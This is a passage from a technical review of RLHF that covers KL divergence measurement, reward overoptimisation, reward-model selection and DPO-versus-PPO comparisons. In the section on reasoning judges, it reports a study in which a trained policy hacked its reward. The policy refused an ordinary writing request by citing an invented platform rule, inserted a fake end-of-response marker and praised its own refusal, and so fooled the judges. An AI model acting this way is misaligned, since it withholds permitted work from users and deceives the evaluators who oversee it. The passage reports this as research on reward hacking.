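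Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, found that about 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the divergence. They then sorted the changes at those tokens by whether they were related to safety. Unrelated changes, such as a different function word or punctuation mark, made up 71.0% of those tokens and 51.7% of their divergence. This supports the point that changes unrelated to the goal can add a lot of KL. Their method trains only on the safety-related changes, about 2% of all tokens, and it improved safety and preserved reasoning better than training on every token.

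*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives related evidence from safety-trained models. The tokens that the base model still favoured more than the trained model did were mostly formatting and punctuation, so the training had changed style as well as harmful content.

KL divergence does not always peak early in the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a defence in which the model assesses a request before committing to a decision. The aligned model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. Both models diverged sharply from the base model starting at the first token and stayed divergent throughout. The divergence profile therefore depends on both the training method and the reference model.

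### Measurement choices that move a curve

KL divergence is not symmetric, which is one reason Lambert calls "KL distance" a colloquial term. The usual plot shows reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's responses, while forward KL averages over the starting model's. Suppose the starting model answers a request harmfully 10% of the time and training cuts this to 0.1%. If nothing else changes, reverse KL is 0.10 nats and forward KL is 0.37. If training cuts the rate further, to one in a million, reverse KL rises only to about 0.11, while forward KL rises to 1.06. Once a policy rarely does something, making it even rarer barely changes reverse KL, because the policy's own responses contain almost no examples of it.

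Some researchers sum the KL divergence over a response and others report the mean per token, and the two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A writes 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.1 nats on each, and policy B writes 400 tokens with 0.05 nats on each. A has the smaller total (10 nats against 20), but B has the smaller mean. The choice of measure matters in RLHF because optimisation often makes responses longer, as Gao and colleagues observed.

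Two published curves are comparable only if they were measured on similar prompts, because KL divergence is averaged over the prompts. If a policy's divergence is 20 nats on harmful requests and 1 nat on ordinary ones, the average is 1.2 nats when 1% of the test prompts are harmful and 10.5 nats when half of them are. For best-of-n, the true divergence also depends on how varied the possible answers to each prompt are, but the standard formula gives the same number for every prompt.

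**Estimator.** Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because there are far too many possible responses. Researchers estimate it from samples. Let $\delta$ be the starting model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The three common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log\delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log\delta$$

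The table applies them to a vocabulary of two tokens. The policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the starting model gives them 0.25 and 0.75.

| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.144 |
| $k_2$ | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.161 |
| $k_3$ | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats. Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ are correct on average, but $k_3$ varies much less from sample to sample, so many people prefer it. However, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that $k_3$ can have severe bias or infinite variance when the two distributions are far apart.

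$k_3$ can perform badly after safety training. Suppose that the starting model opens with "Sure" or "I" equally often, and the trained policy opens with "Sure" once in 1,000 responses. The true divergence on that token is 0.69 nats. In a batch of samples with no "Sure", $k_1$ gives 0.69 but $k_3$ gives 0.19. $k_3$ is correct on average only because its value is about 493 when the rare "Sure" appears. A researcher who measured one method with $k_1$ and another with $k_3$ could therefore find a large difference between two identical policies.

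### The penalty during training

The estimator also affects the policy when developers use it to penalise divergence during training. They can subtract it from the reward, as PPO usually does with $k_1$, or differentiate it in the loss, as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, popular for training reasoning models) does with $k_3$. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Comedy of Estimators* that these are different penalties. When the responses come from the current policy, $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient of reverse KL on average. In the loss, $k_1$ has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without limiting divergence. With $k_3$ in the loss, training in effect minimises forward KL at each token. Two runs with the same $\beta$ may therefore have different training objectives.

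Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each of the four combinations. Training was often unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, and it partly or completely collapsed with $k_3$ in the reward. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward, as in PPO, and with $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO. The PPO combination performed better. For Qwen at $\beta$ = 0.05, its average relative gain over the GRPO combination was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These experiments used rewards from an answer checker and did not test safety, but they show that a gap between a PPO curve and a GRPO curve could come partly from how each method implements its KL penalty.

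Readers may have trouble finding out which direction, normalisation and estimator a given plot uses. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these choices as scattered across the literature. Some developers have also dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, lists GLM-5 and recent Kimi models as examples. Researchers can still measure the divergence of such models, but they can't trace a curve by varying $\beta$.

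### What KL can predict

Most of these problems are much smaller when a researcher keeps the method, prompts and estimator fixed. Gao and colleagues used best-of-n data up to about 6 nats to choose a formula relating true reward to KL, and the formula then predicted their results up to 10 nats. They also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL. Within one method, more draws or training steps increase both optimisation and KL, so researchers can use KL to measure optimisation.

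Developers have used this regularity to make experiments comparable. Lambert recounts that the first researchers to apply RLHF to language models set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ during training, raising it when the policy had moved too far and lowering it when the policy hadn't moved far enough. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same KL, so a difference in reward between them didn't simply reflect how far each had moved.

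KL has also been informative in a comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Lambert reports a 2026 result by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that a model's loss of earlier skills closely followed its divergence from the starting model on the new task ($R^2$ = 0.96). Beirami and colleagues say the reason to keep divergence small is to preserve such skills. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured forward KL, whereas reward-KL plots normally show reverse KL. Their result also covers only the loss of old skills, and a policy that exploits its reward model may still have all of them.

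## Does a better reward-KL curve give a better model by the true standard?

To find out whether a method with higher reward also produces a better model, a researcher has to measure quality all along the reward-KL curve. Human judgments are too expensive to collect on that scale, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the proxies. They could then score every policy with both the proxy and the gold model.

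### The gold-reward experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project to make language models follow instructions. The researchers took 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n sampling. They shifted all scores so the starting policy averaged zero.

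As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Scores on single questions are noisy, and the best of 30,000 responses to this one, an answer about potholes, had a gold score of 0.55. But the average gold score clearly rose and then fell.

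Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This $\beta$ is not the penalty weight in the RLHF objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the first steps away from the starting model raise the gold reward, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further steps stop helping. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it is probably inaccurate very close to the starting model.

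To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its derivative to zero:

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^*_{\mathrm{bon}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but the formula shows that it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt. The reward would return to zero at 25 nats, four times that divergence, but reaching that point would take too many draws to be practical.

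For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and a peak gold reward of $\beta d^*$. The gold reward returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning can easily move a policy that far, so a developer who watches only the proxy reward could train past the peak and end up with a model no better than the original.

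Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so policies could move further from the initial policy before the gold reward fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the large proxies were little better than chance.

Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n, even though best-of-n looks better on a reward-KL plot because it uses less KL. KL is a poor scale for comparing different algorithms, so a fairer test keeps the algorithm fixed.

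### A penalty that raised only the proxy reward

Gao and colleagues trained with PPO at several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than the run without one, so PPO with a penalty is the better method on the usual plot of reward against KL.

The gold reward, however, depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. In the earlier notation, the unplotted quantity $w$ is exploitation, and the lead in proxy reward $F_A(k) - F_B(k)$ equalled the difference in exploitation $w_A(k) - w_B(k)$, so there was no lead in gold reward. The penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the unpenalised run early.

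A developer who chose the penalised method from the plot would not have ended up with a worse model at the same KL, but would have been wrong to expect a better one or to give anything up to get one. The same could be true of Attention Based Credit, which Chan and colleagues supported by showing that it had a higher reward at almost every KL. Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that a method can have this kind of lead without producing a better model by the true standard, but it does not establish that this happened with Attention Based Credit.

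Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to them. PPO also has an implicit penalty, which limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy. This penalty also slows the growth of KL from the starting model, and the researchers did not know why it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty. They reported no measurable improvement for one pair of model sizes, so there may have been a small improvement that they did not detect.

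They did have a suggestion for raising the gold curve itself, which is to collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model during training. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same. The total gold reward is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

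which is $\beta d\log k$ more than in a single stage. This is a prediction from the fitted formula, and they left testing it to later work.

### A gold judge that policies learned to fool

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with much newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores, then used these smaller judges to train three policies with GRPO.

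Some of the judges gave a score immediately. Every policy trained with one of these judges ended in severe reward hacking, with its training judge giving it ever higher scores while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger training judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty, using the 14-billion-parameter judge and a Llama-3.1-8B policy. The policy hacked the reward at every weight they tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), which they consider consistent with Gao and colleagues' 2022 result. The experiment supports the practical lesson that a penalty doesn't repair a flawed reward, but it is not a full replication, because Gao and colleagues found, more specifically, that gold reward is the same at equal KL with or without a penalty.

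The other judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and they reasoned before scoring. At first they seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores for the policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and did not fall afterward, which counts as a success by the 2022 experiment's method.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy had learned to deceive the judge. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the Llama policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing text. It then wrote a marker to suggest that the response had ended, praised its refusal as correct, and invented a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge gave the response a 9. The researchers inspected 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the judge's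 instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still missed it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training and is a much stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4.1 compared each of the policy's responses with one from a baseline model on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar tricks and scored 86.2% on the hard prompts.

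The result depended on whether the reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left it out, the policies exploited only the training judge, and the gold judge's scores fell as usual. One plausible explanation is that judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses, so the same flaws could be exploited in both. Gao and colleagues had raised a related concern about their own set-up, in which the proxies and the gold model were similar networks whose errors might be correlated.

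In a gold-judge experiment, a falling gold score is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a rising one is of improvement. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the two judges disagree about the same responses, so something has gone wrong. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may be exploiting a weakness that the judges share. Distinguishing these cases requires reading the responses or testing them in some other way.

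### When a KL limit protects the true reward

These experiments do not explain why limiting KL should fail. Kwa and colleagues studied this mathematically. Let the proxy reward be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. In Lambert's formula for the optimal policy, the factor that favours high-reward responses becomes

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\cdot e^{X/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the penalty weight. If $V$ and $X$ are independent in the starting model, the two factors act separately. The distribution of $V$ shifts upward exactly as it would if the reward model had no errors, and the shift in $X$ only wastes some of the KL. As the developer relaxes the penalty, the average true reward keeps rising, without limit if $V$ itself has none.

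This argument works only if the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is finite. It is finite for large enough $\beta$ if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every $\beta$, and the formula no longer gives a policy.

With heavy tails, as already noted, a policy can earn a high average reward at almost no KL. To see why, choose a high threshold $t$ and make responses with a proxy reward above $t$ appear with probability $1/t$, leaving everything else in proportion. Those responses alone contribute at least $t \times 1/t = 1$ to the average reward. If they had probability $\bar F(t)$ in the starting model, the cost is approximately

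$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

The table gives the exact KL divergence for two invented starting distributions. In the heavy-tailed one, the probability of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and in the light-tailed one it is $e^{-t}$. In every row, the average reward rises by at least 1.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above $t$ | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
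|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With a light tail, extreme responses are so improbable that making them more common adds about one nat of KL, however the policy does it. With a heavy tail, the added KL shrinks towards zero as the threshold for an extreme response rises. If the high scores come from errors, the true reward does not improve, and no limit on KL, however tight, prevents this.

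Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and their experiments suggest that the exploit requires a large KL divergence with current reward models. They searched for strings of tokens that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best string scored about 2 points more than a typical response, but the language model Llama 2-chat was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used the string in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from Llama 2-chat and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

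A developer can also rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward. The judges in the 2026 experiment couldn't score any response above 9, but the policies hacked them anyway, so heavy tails can't be the whole explanation for overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails because responses with large errors in their favour may also tend to be bad.

They give an example of how little dependence it takes. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when the true reward is below −1 or above 1, and has normal errors with a variance of 4 in between. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, and neither the true reward nor the errors have heavy tails. But selecting for very high proxy scores mostly picks mediocre responses with large positive errors, because these are far more common than excellent responses. However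 strict the selection, the average true reward stays at 1 or below.

### Keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable

If errors are concentrated in certain kinds of response, a developer could try to steer the policy away from those responses directly. KL divergence measures distance from the starting model, but a reward model is reliable near its training data, which may differ from what the starting model produces. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a method on this distinction in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*.

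Their reward model has a second output, which predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. They call a token unsupported if the data would not contain it at that point, and a response unsupported if it includes any such token. During reinforcement learning, their method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves other values unchanged. The policy can then move any distance from the starting model, provided it stays within the kind of text the reward model was trained to score.

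To check whether unsupported responses were the problem, they compared responses from training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with a gold model about which response was better 75.9% of the time when the responses were supported and 58.1% of the time when they were not. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as ordinary training went on.

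The main experiment used a gold model based on Llama3-8B, proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B as the starting policy. With the new method, the gold reward kept rising at large KL divergences. With an ordinary KL penalty, at several strengths, it rose only close to the starting policy and then began to fall. So two policies at the same KL divergence could have very different gold rewards, depending on which responses they had moved towards.

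Gao and colleagues found instead that KL alone determined the gold reward, but the two results are compatible. Changing the strength of a penalty doesn't stop PPO from drifting into text that the reward model can't score reliably. Dai and colleagues' method prevents this, and the share of unsupported tokens may well be the unplotted quantity that separates the methods. A reward-KL plot would not have shown the advantage, because the proxy reward rose under every method.

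Their evidence has the weakness of all gold-model experiments, since a policy could be exploiting errors that the gold model and the proxy share. Dai and colleagues argue that ensemble methods, which train several reward models and use the lowest score or penalise disagreement, have a similar weakness because the models can all overrate the same unfamiliar response. In their experiments, most of the rival methods, including ensembles, still overoptimised.

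### Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

The vertical axis of a reward-KL plot shows scores from a reward model, which developers usually choose by its accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better of two responses on a benchmark. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is a safe way to choose. It used two judges with almost equal accuracy on three benchmarks, both language models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. Each judge was used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B.

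The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B. To find the cause, the researchers counted how often each judge reached the correct verdict for unsound reasons, such as preferring a kind response because it had bullet points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Correct but unsound, Qwen3-14B (%) | Correct but unsound, RRM-32B (%) |
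|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

A judge that rewards bullet points is open to causal Goodhart. Its scores may often be accurate for existing responses, but they stop being accurate once a policy adds bullet points to everything.

Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with how well the trained policies did, while the share of verdicts that were correct for sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These figures overstate the new measure's advantage. The researchers tested only a handful of judges and had trained some of them to give sound reasons. The judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 also varied by only about three percentage points, too little to show much correlation. In addition, Gemini 3 Pro both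 wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. The contrast between the two training runs doesn't depend on any of this.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between how closely a judge agreed with the gold judge and how policies trained with it turned out. Their 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet policies trained with the larger judge lost gold reward, while those trained with the smaller one gained it by deception.

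Accuracy is a better guide when optimisation is mild. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on a new benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores and task results correlated at 0.87. Choosing from 16 responses moves a policy by at most about 1.8 nats of KL divergence, and every response comes from the starting model, so the reward model rarely has to judge anything unfamiliar.

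When Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, using 17 of the reward models, the relationship was much weaker. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly. These had been built from a different branch of the model family than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would still count as a success.

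*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why a reward model could suit one policy and not another. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores to be far enough apart, because it learns by comparing the responses the policy writes. If those responses all receive nearly the same score, the policy gets almost no training signal.

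Suppose a policy usually writes one of three responses, equally often, with true rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks them perfectly. Reward model B scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which ranks one of the three pairs wrongly. The variance of B's scores is 1,900 times that of A's. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, other things being equal. This minimum time is about 12 times as long for A as for B. Multiplying all of A's scores by a constant would help only if they stayed within the allowed range, and A's scores for responses that this policy never writes may already fill the rest of that range.

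They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the *true* reward more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave a better result than training on the true reward, because the proxy separated the policy's responses more clearly.

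The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one starting policy may be a poor choice for another. This fits the failures that Malik and colleagues saw with mismatched models, although they did not test whether low variance was the cause. This dependence also limits what we can conclude about a training method from a reward-KL plot, since a lead measured with one reward model and starting policy may shrink or reverse with another pair.

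## Did DPO's better reward-KL curve carry over to safety and coding tasks?

The paper that introduced DPO showed it beating PPO on a reward-KL plot. Other researchers later compared the two methods on safety data and programming problems, which fairly directly tests whether a better curve carries over to other tasks.

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

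$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

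### The film-review experiment

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write a positive continuation of a film review's opening. A sentiment classifier's scores served as the true reward and determined which of two continuations counted as preferred, so the researchers could plot the true reward itself.

"Direct Preference Optimization" compared DPO, PPO and some other methods over 22 runs, measuring reward and KL after every 100 training steps. The runs used $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO and target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO. DPO had the highest reward at every KL, and the paper concluded that DPO's tradeoff "strictly dominates" PPO's. DPO even beat a version of PPO trained on scores from the classifier used to measure reward. That version had better information than DPO,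 so its lower reward must have come from poor optimisation.

Since the plot used the true reward for the task, a flawed reward model can't explain DPO's lead. If DPO does worse on other tasks, its advantage did not transfer to them.

Rafailov and colleagues had some evidence that DPO's advantage would carry over to other tasks. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. They also trained on conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the public PPO model they tried there did no better than the base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute, which left them without a direct comparison between DPO and a working PPO model on that data.

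### Safety data

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs of responses labeled by experts. The experts marked which response in each pair was more helpful, which was safer, and whether each was safe. For training, the researchers treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one as preferred otherwise.

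The starting model was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The SafeRLHF project's evaluation models, which were not used in training, scored the trained models. The table shows helpfulness relative to the project's own chatbot, and a lower harm score is better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6 |
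| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6 |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8 |
| Same, minus pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8 |
| Same, also minus pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9 |

Plain DPO left almost half of the responses unsafe and made the model less helpful than it was before training. Cleaning the data helped, but no version of DPO came close to PPO on both safety and helpfulness. Results were similar with an older starting model, Llama 1 7B. PPO and iterated DPO were both at least 98% safe, but only PPO improved helpfulness.

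The evaluation models may favour PPO somewhat, because PPO's reward model was trained on the same kind of data and could make the same errors. In a separate test on general conversation, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. This gap is much smaller than the one on SafeRLHF.

### Programming problems

Errors in a reward model matter much less for code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama models on two sets of competition problems, APPS and CodeContests. The table shows the percentage of problems the 34-billion-parameter model solved. It had five attempts at each APPS problem. For each CodeContests problem, it wrote 1,000 programs, checked them against the public tests and submitted ten.

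| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO | not run | not run | not run | 0.0 |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model wrote meaningless code snippets. Iterated DPO did better, but still worse than no preference training. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse on APPS than fine-tuning alone.

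### Why DPO fell behind

Xu and colleagues blame responses that the preference data doesn't cover. In their example, a model can give three responses, and the starting model gives the first two with probability 0.5 each and never gives the third. The data contain a single comparison, in which people preferred the first to the second. If the trained policy gives these two responses with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

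$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, whatever $a$ is. So a policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the loss, even though nobody has judged the third response. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out because its divergence from the starting model is infinite.

Real language models give every response some probability, so the problem is less extreme in practice. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO generates its own responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them, which limited the effect of these errors.

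The risk is greatest when the preference data differ from what the starting model writes. They did on SafeRLHF, where fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the safety rate by 16 points. In the film-review experiment, the starting model itself wrote the preferred continuations. This difference in how well the model matched the data, which the reward-KL curve doesn't show, may explain why DPO's lead didn't carry over.

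Some of the pairs were also poor training data in themselves. Training with DPO on a pair of unsafe responses makes one more likely relative to the other, which may be why removing such pairs improved both scores. Pairs of safe responses were the only ones chosen for helpfulness, so removing them made the model less helpful.

Iterated DPO addresses the mismatch by having the current model write new responses, which a reward model then labels. The model trained in each round becomes the reference model for the next. This recovered all of the missing safety but little of the helpfulness. On APPS, the researchers had to use the dataset's solutions as the preferred responses whenever all of the model's samples failed, which probably brought back some of the mismatch.

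### How much depends on tuning

PPO may have won because experts tuned it, and Xu and colleagues' own results are good evidence for this. With a batch size of 64 and without their improvements, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, below iterated DPO's 34.2%. Normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better a response is than expected) raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. A researcher who tested only the first version would have reported that DPO was better for code.

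Tuning doesn't explain all of PPO's advantage, since even untuned PPO earned a higher reward than DPO on general conversation (0.706 against 0.611, from a reward model used only for testing). But Xu and colleagues studied PPO's training settings in detail, while for DPO they mainly varied the data and the starting model, which may have favored PPO. Similarly, PPO's weak curve in the film-review plot could partly reflect the settings Rafailov and colleagues chose.

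### Later comparisons

DPO again had the advantage in a large benchmark, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave each algorithm the same tuning budget, with three values for each of three settings, and made more than 3,500 training runs in total. They started from Google's Gemma 2B and had a 7-billion-parameter judge compare each trained model with the untrained one. The table shows win rates for five of the 18 algorithms in their results.

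| Algorithm | Summarisation (%) | Helpful and harmless conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

DPO beat PPO by 10 points or more on both tasks. With 200 prompts per method, that lead is only a little over two standard errors, and the judge was correct about 70% of the time. IPO, a close relative of DPO, shows a clearer change between tasks. It tied for second on summarisation but came thirteenth on conversation, where it barely beat the untrained model.

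The DPO that Spangher and colleagues used also differed from the one that failed on SafeRLHF. They ran it online, collecting new preferences during training, whereas the original DPO learns only from a fixed set of preference pairs.

Rankings can change with model size too. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the same code for every algorithm. At 1.5 billion parameters, a GRPO variant scored highest, at 58.0%, followed by plain fine-tuning (54.4%) and DPO (49.1%). SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the comparison with the starting model, scored 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%) and plain fine-tuning (76.4%).

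Much of that reversal came from formatting. The scoring above required a set answer format, which SimPO followed especially well. Under more lenient scoring, SimPO falls to about 81% and fine-tuning rises to about 80%. The differences between algorithms also nearly vanished outside the training task. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the spread was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on harder mathematics problems.

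Li did not include PPO, test safety or code, or run GRPO at the largest size, so the results can't settle the dispute between DPO and PPO. They are still a good reason to distrust any ranking from a single task and model size, including the one from GPT-2-large on film reviews.

### Why a reward model can help

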